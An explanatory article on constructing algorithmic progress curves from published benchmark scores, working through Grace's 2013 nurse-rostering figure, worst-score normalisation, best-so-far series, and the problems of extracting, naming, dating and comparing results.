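# Building progress curves from published benchmark results: worst-score normalisation, best-so-far series and hidden declines

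## What a progress curve is and what it is made from

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to solve a class of problems, such as factoring numbers or scheduling hospital shifts. Algorithms for the same task improve over the years, sometimes by a factor of thousands and sometimes hardly at all. A progress curve plots this improvement, with time along the bottom and performance on a fixed test up the side.

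Rates of improvement differ so much between tasks that a general figure is of little use. In 2021, Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson compared the running times of successive algorithms for 113 problems. According to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), they found dramatic improvement in 14% of the problems and minimal improvement in around half. Between 30% and 43% improved at least as fast as Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. Theory gives the number of steps an algorithm needs for problems like these, but it can't predict how well a program will do on many practical tasks. For example, nobody can work out on paper how good a roster a scheduling program will find, so someone has to run the program and record the result.

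Forecasters ask how fast algorithms improve because hardware and software both make computers more capable, and the two can improve at different rates. The question matters especially to people who forecast AI, because if AI systems take over the work of improving AI, that speed will help determine how fast everything after that happens.

### Scores and record tables

A benchmark is a fixed problem or test set on which researchers score algorithms, and a score is the number an algorithm gets on it. In scheduling, each problem instance counts as a separate benchmark, while a speech recognition benchmark may consist of many hours of recordings. On some benchmarks a higher score is better, as with the percentage of correct answers. On others a lower score is better, so a falling line shows improvement. Examples of such scores are running time in seconds, the number of words transcribed wrongly,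 and the penalty of a roster, which is a weighted sum of the rules and wishes it breaks.

A record table lists algorithms in rows and benchmarks in columns, with dated scores in the cells. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reprints one that João Marques-Silva presented in 2010. It covers Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of determining whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the formula true. The excerpt below gives times in seconds, so lower is better.

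| Solver and year | bf1355-638 | design_1 | 4pipe_4_ooo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posit, 1994 | 310.93 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |
| Grasp, 1996 | 0.02 | 34.55 | over 1,800 |
| Chaff, 2003 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 17.47 |
| Minisat, 2003 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 110.97 |
| Picosat, 2008 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 44.95 |

An entry of "over 1,800" is still a result, because it means that the solver hit the half-hour time limit. A missing cell means that nobody published a score for that algorithm on that benchmark. Marques-Silva's table has no missing cells because it compares every solver on every problem. Tables compiled from many papers have many missing cells, since each team tests its new algorithm only on the few benchmarks it cares about. In the nurse-rostering records behind Grace's scheduling curve, most cells are missing.

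To get a progress curve from the table, one plots the scores in a column by date and joins them with a line. Even this small example requires some decisions. There are two solvers for 2003, and each beats the other on one of the harder problems. A timeout has no exact value to plot. The 2008 solver was slower on all three problems than the best solver of 2003, and one must choose whether to show that. Combining the columns is harder still, because the third problem would account for almost all of a plain sum of the times.

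Grace could not tell whether the solvers ran on computers from their own time or on computers from 2010. When MIRI announced *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, it defined algorithmic progress as better performance per fixed amount of computing hardware. If each solver ran on a computer from its own time, part of the improvement in the table came from faster hardware and doesn't count as algorithmic progress under that definition.

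The scores in a record table can come from three kinds of source. The first is scattered papers, where each team reports on its own algorithm, usually on its own machines. The second is competitions, whose organisers run all the entries under one set of rules; the SAT competition of 2007 produced 78,507 running times on fixed hardware. The third is re-run studies, in which researchers run old and new programs on the same problems under the same conditions. Robert Bixby reported one such test in 2010, in which versions of the optimisation program CPLEX from 1991 to 2007 were run on 1,852 problems. Scattered papers are usually the easiest source to obtain but the hardest to interpret. Grace, who used all three, suggested at the end of the survey that running historical algorithms on modern hardware could give more reliable data.

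### The survey of 2013 and its purpose

Grace collected these data to inform a debate about what happens once AI improves itself. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design a still better machine, and so on, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a MIRI report from the same year as Grace's, Yudkowsky (2013) framed this as a question about returns, asking how much further improvement an AI gets from reinvesting the improvement it has just made.

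Reinvesting the gains from research could lead to a stall or to explosive growth. Suppose that an amount of research work w brings a gain of only log(w). Reinvesting that gain brings log(w + log(w)). With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the gain rises only from 6.908 to 6.915, so the process has nearly stopped. Yudkowsky compares the alternatives to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each fission yields on average. The reaction dies out if that number is below one, grows if it is above one, and grows explosively if it is well above one.

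No one could observe self-improving AI in 2013, so Grace used progress curves to study how people had improved algorithms. If algorithms consistently become twice as good within six months to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Large jumps in performance would make it easier for one group to get far ahead of the others. Grace cautioned that past rates are weak evidence about future progress, because advanced AI would probably be a more productive researcher than any human and would attract far more money.

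Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees the key question as whether the loop of AI improving AI is strong enough to accelerate over time even with computing power held fixed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The biggest reason they give is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had historically.

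Grace's six domains were SAT solving, game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace describes the survey as "a collection of first glances" at areas where improvement is easy to measure. Its main finding is that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. The results for individual domains are in units that can't be converted into one another. SAT solvers in competitions improved by 5 to 15% a year, the largest number anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, and some programs for mixed integer programming (optimisation in which certain quantities must be whole numbers) doubled in speed every year. Grace advised readers to treat many such estimates as optimistic, because fast-moving problems attract more attention.

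Grace described steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning. The survey cites the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose impression was that software for vision and language tends to level off well below human ability, and Roger K. Moore, who thought that error rates in transcribing conversation were settling at 20 to 50%. Deep neural networks then exceeded these levels of performance, so extending the flattening curves of 2013 by eye would have given badly wrong forecasts. The survey includes an early sign of the change, an email in which Yann LeCun describes the ImageNet image-recognition contest of October 2012, where the winners had 15% error and everyone else had 25%. *Trends in algorithmic progress* (AI Impacts, 2017) notes that progress in machine learning had sped up since the survey.

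### Outputs and inputs

Grace would have liked to know how much improvement a year of an intelligent person's time produces. That requires a measure of inputs, and research effort is hard to measure. Even when a chess program has a single author, outsiders do not know how many hours the author spends on it or how many of its ideas came from other people's programs. So the survey mostly records outputs, above all speed and accuracy. Developers also want programs that are general, usable and easy to maintain, and will sometimes give up speed for these qualities.

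Outputs alone still support some inferences. The number of people working on a problem probably changes little over two or three years, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden jump in the curve. Hardware is also an input, and its growth is roughly known, so its contribution can be estimated and subtracted. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace estimated how much a doubling of computing power improved play in chess and Go, and attributed the remaining improvement to software.

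The share of progress credited to software depends heavily on how much a doubling of processor speed is estimated to improve play. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the stronger one's chance of winning. One comparison in the survey puts the gain from a doubling at between 0 and 30 Elo points, while the figure commonly given on chess forums is 60. If processors double in speed every two years, the forum figure attributes 30 of the 50 points a year to hardware and 20 to software. The survey comparison attributes 35 to 50 points to software. Grace settled on about half for hardware and called the estimates very noisy.

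Later researchers have tried to bring inputs back in. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how to use a time series of algorithm quality and one of research inputs to predict progress after AI automates the research. The prediction depends crucially on the return on research effort. If that return is above one, the feedback loop sustains itself. But the prediction can be no better than the output series it uses, in this case algorithm quality. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as the yearly fall in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. It gives a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

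### Speeding up on one scale, slowing down on another

Readers of a progress curve usually want to know whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. Grace warns that progress that is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other. Grace's example is chess, where a faster program examines more positions, looks more levels (single moves) ahead, and wins more games, but these three quantities grow in different ways.

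Other figures in the survey can be used to quantify this. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a chess program must run six times as fast to search one level deeper. In experiments in the 1970s, Ken Thompson found that each level was worth around 200 Elo points for programs rated between 1,400 and 2,000. An imaginary program might start at 1,400 points, examine a million positions per move, and double in speed every year with no other change.

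| Year | Positions per move | Extra levels searched | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 0 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 2 million | 0.39 | 1,477 |
| 2 | 4 million | 0.77 | 1,555 |
| 3 | 8 million | 1.16 | 1,632 |
| 4 | 16 million | 1.55 | 1,709 |

Progress appears to accelerate when measured by the number of positions, since the program adds one million in the first year and eight million in the fourth. It appears steady when measured by the rating, which rises 77 points a year, and appears to slow when measured by the percentage change in the rating, which falls from 5.5% to 4.7%. Grace describes the levels as growing logarithmically, the positions exponentially and the rating linearly. Growth in levels is relative to the program's speed, while growth in positions and rating is relative to the number of doublings. The rating rises steadily only within this range, because Thompson found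 that each further level added less above 2,000 points.

Accuracy behaves the same way. Suppose a translation program gets 50% of sentences right, then 75%, then 87.5%. Progress appears to be slowing, because the gain has halved from 25 points to 12.5. Measured by the share of wrong sentences, which halves each time, progress is steady. Measured by the number of correct sentences per wrong one, which goes from 1 to 3 to 7, it is accelerating. Grace's "always" is literally true of any series that keeps improving, because relabelling each score with a number that doubles every year makes the curve bend upwards. Nobody would choose that scale, but it shows that the shape of a curve means little without a reason for the scale. Grace suggests usefulness as one guide, since an extra point of accuracy arguably makes a translation program more useful near 90% than near 30%. For predicting self-improvement,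 the better measure is probably the one also used for the inputs.

The choice of what to measure affects the rate of progress as well as the shape of the curve, and "algorithmic progress" can refer to different quantities. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at around 3× a year from the falling price of running models that reach a given benchmark score, after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its much higher figure on the computation needed to train a model to a given capability.

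Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests four measures of AI capability for a recent speed-up. Three show strong evidence of one, including METR's time horizon, and the fourth shows none. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 50% of the time. Epoch AI takes its logarithm before testing it, because steady doubling would look like acceleration on the raw scale. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling is a straight line, so an upward bend means that the doublings are coming faster.

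The estimate that moved the forecasters in November 2026 is sensitive in the same way. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's figure for Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders have little chance of settling the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

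## The nurse-rostering curve of 2013, step by step

Grace built the survey's nurse-rostering curve entirely from scores in scattered papers. The curve takes up less than two pages, but building it took every step of the method: collecting the results, dividing them by the worst recorded score and keeping only the best result so far. Readers need to know what a roster's score measures to understand the curve.

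### Nurse rostering and the penalty

A nurse roster states which shift, if any, each nurse works on each day of a planning period, often about a month. It has to cover nights, weekends and holidays with nurses who differ in their skills, contracts and wishes. *Novel Heuristic and Metaheuristic Approaches to the Automated Scheduling of Healthcare Personnel* (Curtois, 2008) reports that senior nurses in many hospitals still drew up the rosters by hand and often took the work home.

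One instance in the thesis, ORTEC01, has 16 nurses, four types of shift and 31 days. If each nurse works at most one shift a day, there are five options for each of 496 nurse-days, and the number of possible rosters has 347 digits. No known algorithm is guaranteed to find the best roster for every instance in a practical time, so most programs search for a good roster and then stop.

Only a few rules in Curtois's version of the problem are hard, meaning that a roster must obey them. Each shift must have exactly the required number of nurses, they must have the right skills, and nobody can work the same type of shift twice in one day. All the other rules are soft. Burke, Curtois and colleagues, in *A Time Predefined Variable Depth Search for Nurse Rostering*, explain that the rules and requests typically conflict so much that no roster could satisfy them all. A roster may therefore break a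 soft rule, but this adds to its penalty in proportion to the importance of the rule and the severity of the breach:

penalty of a roster = sum, over all nurses and all soft rules, of (weight of the rule × amount by which the nurse's schedule breaks it)

Métivier, Boizumault and Loudni (2009), in *Relaxation de contraintes globales pour la résolution de nurse-rostering problems*, give a small example with eight nurses and 21 days. Each working day beyond four in a row adds 1,000 to the penalty, and an isolated day off adds 100. Every nurse should have between four and eight morning shifts, and each shift too few or too many adds 10. A nurse who works six days in a row, has one isolated day off and gets only three morning shifts would therefore add 2,000 + 100 + 10 = 2,110. If the other seven schedules break no rules, the roster scores 2,110. A roster scores zero only if it grants every wish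 and breaks no rule.

Whoever sets up an instance chooses the weights, so a penalty is meaningful only within its own instance. Jeffrey Kingston's paper in the proceedings of the 14th PATAT conference on automated timetabling (2024) lists the best known scores for 27 instances from the Nottingham collection. They range from 0 on six instances to 7,081 on one called MER. That 7,081 may be the lowest penalty that MER's rules and weights allow, so it isn't evidence of a bad roster.

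Scores can also vary widely within one instance. Curtois turned some of ORTEC01's hard rules into soft rules with a weight of 10,000 to fit the format of the collection. A simple program in the thesis swaps one day's work between two nurses whenever the swap lowers the penalty. In five runs on ORTEC01, it ended with scores between 8,927 and 20,192, while the best known roster scores 270.

### The Nottingham collection

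Before this collection existed, it was hard to tell whether one rostering algorithm was better than another. Burke and colleagues give two reasons for the lack of public test problems: hospital data are often confidential, and there is no typical nurse-rostering problem. Papers tended to report that their rosters were better than handmade ones, or that the nurses were satisfied. Curtois commented that anyone looking for the best method had to rely partly on guesswork.

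The remedy was a public website at the University of Nottingham with problem instances, the best known rosters and the software needed to score new ones. The scoring rules are complicated, so two teams that each programmed the penalty from a written description might get slightly different formulas and unknowingly solve different problems. Curtois therefore published the source code of the penalty calculation and a program that checks submitted rosters. *A Shift Sequence Based Approach for Nurse Scheduling* (Brucker, Burke and colleagues, 2009) presented a new benchmark data set in a journal.

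The thesis lists ten instances, with 4 to 46 nurses and planning periods of 26 to 31 days. Most come from real hospital data with the confidential details removed, and one is a fictional test that uses every type of rule. The collection later grew much larger. *New approaches to nurse rostering benchmark instances* (Burke and Curtois, 2014) reports that the instances came from industrial partners, other researchers and earlier publications, and that most are real applications.

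The site's list of results was the useful part for a progress curve. It compiled published algorithms' results on the instances from the papers that introduced those algorithms. Nobody had re-run the algorithms side by side for the list.

### The procedure

Grace describes the construction of the figure in a few paragraphs. It can be written as seven steps:

1. Take every published score from the site, with its algorithm, benchmark and year. In 2013 this gave 16 algorithms, published over nine years, and 48 benchmarks. Most of the 768 cells in this record table were missing.
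2. Drop every benchmark with fewer than two results.
3. Drop every benchmark that an algorithm had already solved perfectly the first time anyone measured it.
4. Drop every benchmark whose results all come from a single year.
5. For each remaining benchmark, find the worst score in the whole data set. Since lower penalties are better, this is the highest one.
6. For each year, find the best score reported on the benchmark up to then.
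7. Divide the result of step 6 by the result of step 5, and plot this ratio against the year, with one line per benchmark.

The last three steps amount to one formula:

height of the line in year t = lowest score reported up to year t ÷ highest score reported in any year

The height is always between 0 and 1, and a falling line shows improvement. Grace divided each score by the worst one to make the benchmarks more comparable, because their scores have different possible ranges, though the ratio can also mislead. The worst (highest) score can come from any year, so the line starts below 1 if a later algorithm did worse than the first.

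The exclusions remove benchmarks that could not show a change over time. A benchmark with only one result, or with all its results from the same year, gives a point instead of a line. If the first score was perfect, nobody could improve on it. But a problem solved at the first attempt is also evidence about algorithms, so excluding it affects what the remaining lines represent.

Grace left one result out of the figure but still used it to set the scale for its benchmark. It was a 1984 score on a benchmark called Musa, from long before the other results in the data set, and Grace used it as the worst score for Musa. The figure's horizontal axis starts in 1999, so the Musa line begins partway through the benchmark's history.

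### A worked example

The following invented results show what the procedure does. Benchmark A has four scores, while B and C have two each.

| Benchmark | Year | Reported score | Best so far | Worst recorded | Height of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| A | 2003 | 60 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| A | 2006 | 80 | 60 | 100 | 0.6 |
| A | 2009 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| B | 2001 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
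| B | 2005 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 |
| C | 2002 | 10,450 | 10,450 | 10,450 | 1 |
| C | 2008 | 430 | 430 | 10,450 | 0.04 |

If a different algorithm produced each of these eight scores, the record table has 24 cells, 16 of them empty. All three benchmarks are kept, because each has results from at least two years and none started with a perfect score.

The line for A falls from 1 to 0.6, stays there until 2009 and then falls to 0.5. The 2006 algorithm does not change the line because its score of 80 is worse than the 60 from 2003. The line for B is flat at 0.8 because the first score is divided by the later, worse score of 25. The line for C drops almost to 0. C is modelled on ORTEC01. Its first roster breaks one rule with a weight of 10,000 and has 450 points of other faults, while its second roster keeps that rule and has 430 points of faults.

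Real scores produce the same shapes. Métivier and colleagues compared their program with earlier ones on four of the Nottingham instances. On LLR, an earlier method had scored 366 and theirs scored 314, so a line based on only these two scores would fall from 1 to 0.86. On Millar, the first published method scored 1,690, and a later method and then the new program found perfect rosters, so the line would drop from 1 to 0 and stay there. The new program did worse than the old ones on the other two instances, scoring 63 against an earlier 6 on an Ikegami instance and 13 against an earlier 5 on GPost. These two lines would be flat, at about 0.10 and 0.38.

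### Labels that contradict the text

The survey's text and the figure's labels are inconsistent about what the lines show. In the text, Grace describes the best scores so far on each benchmark, which means one line per benchmark. According to the caption, each line represents a different algorithm, and the vertical axis is labelled "Ratio of best time to worst time".

The text is almost certainly right. The data come from the papers that introduced the algorithms, so each algorithm would normally have only one date, and a line that runs over several years needs results from several algorithms on the same benchmark. The scores are also penalties, which measure the quality of a roster and not the time it took to find. A reader who sees only the figure would think that a fall from 1 to 0.5 meant programs had become twice as fast, when in fact the penalty had halved.

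### Grace's own caveats

Grace notes that the hardware was not constant and was generally whatever was standard at the time, so the curve reflects both better algorithms and faster computers. The effect of hardware depends on the benchmark, and on some benchmarks it could account for an entire fall in the curve. In the PATAT proceedings, Kingston gives results for the same rostering program after five minutes and after an hour, which is roughly like giving it a computer 12 times as fast. The penalty fell from 2,824 to 261 on an instance called CHILD, but was 175 both times on Musa.

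Another caveat is that researchers often had goals other than the lowest possible score. Grace gives the example of an algorithm meant to work on a broad range of problems. The Ikegami result is another example. The earlier program needed 1,851 minutes to reach a penalty of 6, while Métivier and colleagues limited their program to one hour and reached 63 after about 11 minutes. They wanted to show that their general method could compete with specialised ones, and they considered 63 a good result because the roster broke only rules with a weight of 1. The score is about ten times worse, but a hospital that needs a roster within the hour might prefer the newer program.

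Grace also warns that later results were often worse than earlier ones, and that the figure doesn't show this because it plots only the best performance so far. A flat line usually means that a benchmark had just two results and the second was worse, like B in the invented table. Grace concedes that such a line is arguably little better evidence of slow progress than a single result, because there are always algorithms that do badly on a given problem.

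Grace keeps the flat lines but drops the benchmarks with one result because a second result suggests that someone was working on the benchmark without making progress, whereas with a single result there may have been progress that nobody reported. This is reasonable if the second team was trying to beat the first team's score, but much weaker if it wanted speed or generality, a possibility that Grace's caveat about goals allows. The Ikegami line, for example, would be flat even though the newer program achieved much of what its developers wanted.

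### What Grace concluded from the figure

Grace did not average the nurse-rostering lines, fit a trend to them or calculate a rate of progress from the data. The survey's summary gives a rate for only one type of optimisation problem, mixed integer programming. It describes progress on the others as "more inconsistent (and harder to determine)", without naming scheduling. The concluding section does not discuss scheduling either, and suggests combinatorial optimisation, which includes nurse rostering, as an area for future investigation.

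This restraint was justified. The rate for mixed integer programming comes from Bixby's re-run study, apparently done on fixed hardware. The nurse-rostering figure did not control for hardware, so it can't have contributed to the survey's main finding about the relative gains from algorithms and hardware. It shows only that, where a benchmark's line falls, someone found a better roster than any reported before.

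### What became of the instances

In 2013 a reader of the figure could not tell how much further each line could fall, because the lowest possible penalty on most benchmarks was unknown. Researchers have since worked it out for many of them. In 2014 Burke and Curtois applied two methods to the collection, an ejection chain method and branch and price. The ejection chain method looks for improvements by linking many small swaps together. Branch and price divides the possible rosters into groups and calculates a lower limit on the penalty in each. The best roster found so far is optimal once no group can contain a better one.

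According to Kingston's paper in the PATAT proceedings, which cites these results, nearly all of the best known rosters for the 27 instances it lists are optimal. The six with a penalty of zero must be optimal, since a penalty can't be negative. *Speed Comparison*, a test published by the maker of a rostering program, lists 18 of the 27 as solved to proven optimality, including Musa, LLR and GPost. A vendor's test is weak evidence by itself, but this one agrees with Kingston's account.

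These numbers can't be converted into a share of Grace's 48 benchmarks, because the sets differ. Only two of the ten instances in Curtois's thesis appear under the same name among Kingston's 27. Researchers have solved a large part of the classic collection, but these numbers don't show that they have solved nearly all the benchmarks in Grace's data.

The proofs show that the best possible score on GPost is 5, which the earlier program had already found when Métivier and colleagues scored 13. That line would be flat because no lower score was possible. The Ikegami line would have looked equally stagnant in 2009, but later researchers improved on the earlier program's score of 6, and the best known score is now 2. On LLR the optimum is 301, so a line that starts at 366 can never fall below 0.82.

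GPost also shows a limit of the rule that drops benchmarks with a perfect first score. A penalty of zero is obviously perfect, but nobody can know that a penalty of 5 is perfect until someone proves that 4 is impossible, so a benchmark like GPost stays in the figure as a flat line.

Researchers now mostly use other test problems, which Kingston regrets because the original instances are so varied. Faasse (2024), in *Comparing the performance of state-of-the-art algorithms for the nurse rostering problem*, identifies three sets as relevant today. Two come from international competitions held in 2010 (60 instances) and 2014–2015 (88 instances). Curtois and Rong Qu published the third in 2014, with instances ranging from 8 employees over two weeks to 150 employees over a full year. For this set too, Kingston reports that many of the known results are optimal, but the five largest instances still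 have a significant gap between the best roster found and the proven lower limit.

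## Collecting results from papers and deciding which are comparable

Grace could take the nurse-rostering scores from a website that had already gathered them. Most problems have no such list, so anyone who wants a progress curve must first build the record table by finding the papers, copying out the scores, working out which names refer to the same thing, dating each score and deciding which scores are comparable. Two people who decide differently can get very different curves from the same papers.

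### Finding the papers

One way to find papers is to start from a few well-known ones and follow citations in both directions. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, did this for programs that learn from networks, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Language models screened the candidates by title and abstract and discarded papers on other subjects. Ritzert checked 30 of these decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. By 15 October 2026 the collection held 27,723 results on 111 datasets from 885 peer-reviewed papers. It leaves out papers without a version on the preprint server arXiv, and about 20% of papers at three leading machine learning conferences have none.

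The other way is to use an existing collection. In machine learning the largest was Papers with Code, a website whose users maintained tables of results for each task and dataset. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) took 3,765 benchmarks from it. Only 51% of these had results from three or more dates, and a benchmark with two dates gives a curve with at most one step.

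Ott and colleagues also estimated how many record-setting results Papers with Code had missed. They picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of these papers and found a new record in 14, or 3.84%. If the same share holds for all 7,595, about 291 papers set records, and the site covered 95 of them, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Even at half, a curve built from the site's data will often show a record late or not at all.

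Meta, which had bought Papers with Code in 2019, shut it down on 24–25 July 2025 without notice, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026). The site's 9,327 leaderboards disappeared, and its address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Codesota offers its own leaderboards as a replacement, so it has an interest in the story, but Coursera's *papers with code* gives a similar account of what happened to the data. Copies survive on GitHub and Hugging Face, but nobody has added results to them since the closure. A best-so-far series drawn from these copies up to the present will therefore be flat after July 2025, even if researchers have achieved better scores since.

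Niels Rogge of Hugging Face is trying to revive the site. AI agents read papers and generate leaderboards, and Rogge verifies the results. So far the agents have read only high-impact papers that he already knew held records. This selection is sensible for finding the current leader on a benchmark, but it makes the leaderboards a poor source for a raw series, because ordinary and disappointing results were never collected.

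### Copying out the scores

A paper's results table usually gives scores for the new algorithm, its variants and older methods. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025), in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*, found that most automatic extraction systems keep only the best score from each paper.

Collecting only the best results from papers discards most of the evidence. For *MetaLead*, Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) copied out by hand every result in the text and tables of 43 papers. They collected 3,568 results, whereas an earlier team had taken 295 best results from the same papers. The 3,568 comprised 1,919 baselines, 809 results from the proposed methods and 840 from variations on them. A record table needs the baseline scores because they show how an old method did when someone else ran it.

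Copying thousands of results by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. Extraction is measured by precision, the share of extracted entries that are correct, and recall, the share of the entries in the papers that the system finds. Timmer and colleagues tested eight models on their 43 papers, giving them a list of permitted names to choose from. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 99% of the individual score values but only 52% of the complete entries, in which the task, training data, test data, metric, score and type of experiment all had to be correct. Without the list, it found only 27% of the complete entries, while several of the weaker models did almost as well as before. Some of these errors are only differences in naming, since a model that added "(test)" to a dataset's name could fail the exact match.

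Those models are now old, and newer ones copy numbers almost perfectly. Ritzert ran six models on ten papers and compared their values pair by pair. Excluding one dataset with confusing units, the values differed by more than rounding in only 30 of 16,298 comparisons. The models' outputs differed mainly in which rows they included and what they called the methods. Checked against hand annotation of ten papers, Ritzert's whole system had a recall of 63.9% and, once rows already known to be incompatible were removed, a precision of 99.2%.

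If the system misses a record in the paper that set it, the record may still enter the table later, when another paper repeats it as a baseline, but with too late a date. A false score that is too good can do more lasting damage, because it stays at the top of a best-so-far series until someone beats it or notices the mistake. At a precision of 99.2%, about 220 of the 27,723 results would be wrong, or two per dataset on average. Ritzert therefore looks for outliers and excludes some results by hand.

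Measured error rates in other fields vary with the difficulty of the material. *EviSearch* (2026) describes a system that extracts 133 items from each report of a prostate cancer trial, with 91.7% of the values correct. If a person corrected every error among the 15.6% of values that the system set aside for review, accuracy would rise to 95.2%, removing about two fifths of the errors. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (2026), an agent using Claude Fable 5 extracted whole curves of experimental limits from physics papers. Of the 281 curves it produced, 79.4% agreed with the reference values point by point, but only 52.6% of the 272 eligible curves both agreed and covered enough of the reference curve. Extracting benchmark scores from graphs instead of tables will probably give results closer to those for the dark matter curves.

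### Deciding which names mean the same thing

Papers use different names for the same task and different units for the same metric. In *Efficient Performance Tracking*, Şahinuç, Tran and colleagues (2024) cite "named entity recognition" and "name tagging", two names for the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text. They also had to convert fractions into percentages, since one paper may report 0.85 where another reports 85. Ott and colleagues found 87 metrics for which Papers with Code treated higher scores as better on some benchmarks and lower scores as better on others. If such a mistake goes unnoticed, the worst result on a benchmark is treated as the best.

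Method names are harder to match, because a small change of name may or may not indicate a different algorithm. Ritzert treats "GCN", "GCN*" and "GCN (tuned)" as one method, the graph convolutional network, a simple and widely used baseline. But researchers don't agree on how much one can add to a GCN before it becomes a different method. Ritzert mostly trusts them to choose a new name when they make a large change.

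Misclassifying a new version of an old method distorts the curve. If a team only chooses better settings and the record table treats the tuned version as a new algorithm, the curve shows an algorithmic advance that never took place. If a team adds an important new idea but keeps the old name, merging the two versions credits the idea to the older method, and perhaps to an earlier year.

### Choosing a date

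A result has at least three possible dates: when someone first ran the program, when they submitted the result, and when it was published. The date of the first run is usually unknown, and even the publication date can be ambiguous. Curtois's thesis has July 2007 on its title page, but the university's repository lists it under 2008. A one-year difference matters more for Grace's nurse-rostering algorithms, which all appeared within nine years, than on a curve that covers half a century.

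Results can be dated more precisely when a benchmark's organisers keep a log of submissions. The University of Twente's *High School Timetabling Project (HSTT)* has one for school timetables. On 29 January 2016 it recorded a solution with a penalty of 0 for a Finnish school, where the best known penalty had been 1 since 2011. Dating this result by a later journal article would make the flat stretch of the curve too long.

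Every result should have the same kind of date. Otherwise, a method with a submission date may seem to precede one that was already in use but has only a publication date.

### Several scores for the same pair

Record tables often list several scores for one algorithm on one benchmark. Curtois gives an example from tests on the ORTEC01 instance, where lower penalties are better. A new program reached a penalty of 736 after 30 minutes, 706 after an hour and 541 after 12 hours. The older program's best roster ever, found in a run of about 24 hours, scored 681. Someone who enters the new program's one-hour score will therefore record a decline in performance, from 681 to 706, while someone who enters its 12-hour score will record a large improvement, from 681 to 541.

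People had also made a roster with a penalty of 587 by alternately running the older program and changing its roster by hand. This was the best roster known before the new program's long run, so it belongs in a list of best known rosters, but its penalty isn't the score of any algorithm.

The date attached to each duplicate also matters. In this invented example, scores are percentages of correct answers. Method X appears in 2018 with 70%. In 2020, method Y appears with 72%, and another team tunes X and gets 76%. In 2022, method Z appears with 77% in a paper that also reports 73% for X. The table gives the best-so-far series under four rules.

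| Rule | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First score of each method, dated by its first appearance | 70 | 72 | 77 | 7 |
| Average score of each method, dated by its first appearance | 73 | 73 | 77 | 4 |
| Best score of each method, dated by its first appearance | 76 | 76 | 77 | 1 |
| Every score, dated by the paper that reports it | 70 | 76 | 77 | 7 |

The first rule uses the scores that inventors reported for their own methods. The third compares each method's best score, and under it nearly all the progress disappears. This may underrate method Z, which has had one attempt while X has had three, and later teams may raise Z's score by tuning it. The fourth rule shows what was achievable in each year, but its rise in 2020 comes from better tuning of an old method, not from method Y. The third rule is probably the closest to a curve of algorithmic progress in the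 narrow sense, provided that the newest points are treated as provisional.

### What has to match

Two scores are fully comparable if a difference between them could only come from the algorithms. In practice this requires the same hardware, time limit, data split, metric and number of runs, or at least a way to correct for any that differ.

Hardware and time limits matter most for programs that keep searching for better answers, as the ORTEC01 scores show. To reduce the problem, Curtois suggests that researchers record how many candidate rosters a program examined, since this number doesn't depend on the speed of the computer. The measure is still imperfect, because one program may do far more work per roster than another.

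A data split divides a dataset into examples for training a program and examples for testing it. If two teams split the same dataset differently, they test their programs on different examples. A program may also do better on material that resembles its training data, so MetaLead lists the training and test data separately.

The number of runs matters because many programs make random choices and score differently each time. Suppose a program's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will then be about 1.5 points above the average. If one paper reports the average and the next reports the best of ten, the curve rises by about 1.5 points even if the two programs are equally good. Ritzert found that the share of graph-learning papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there since.

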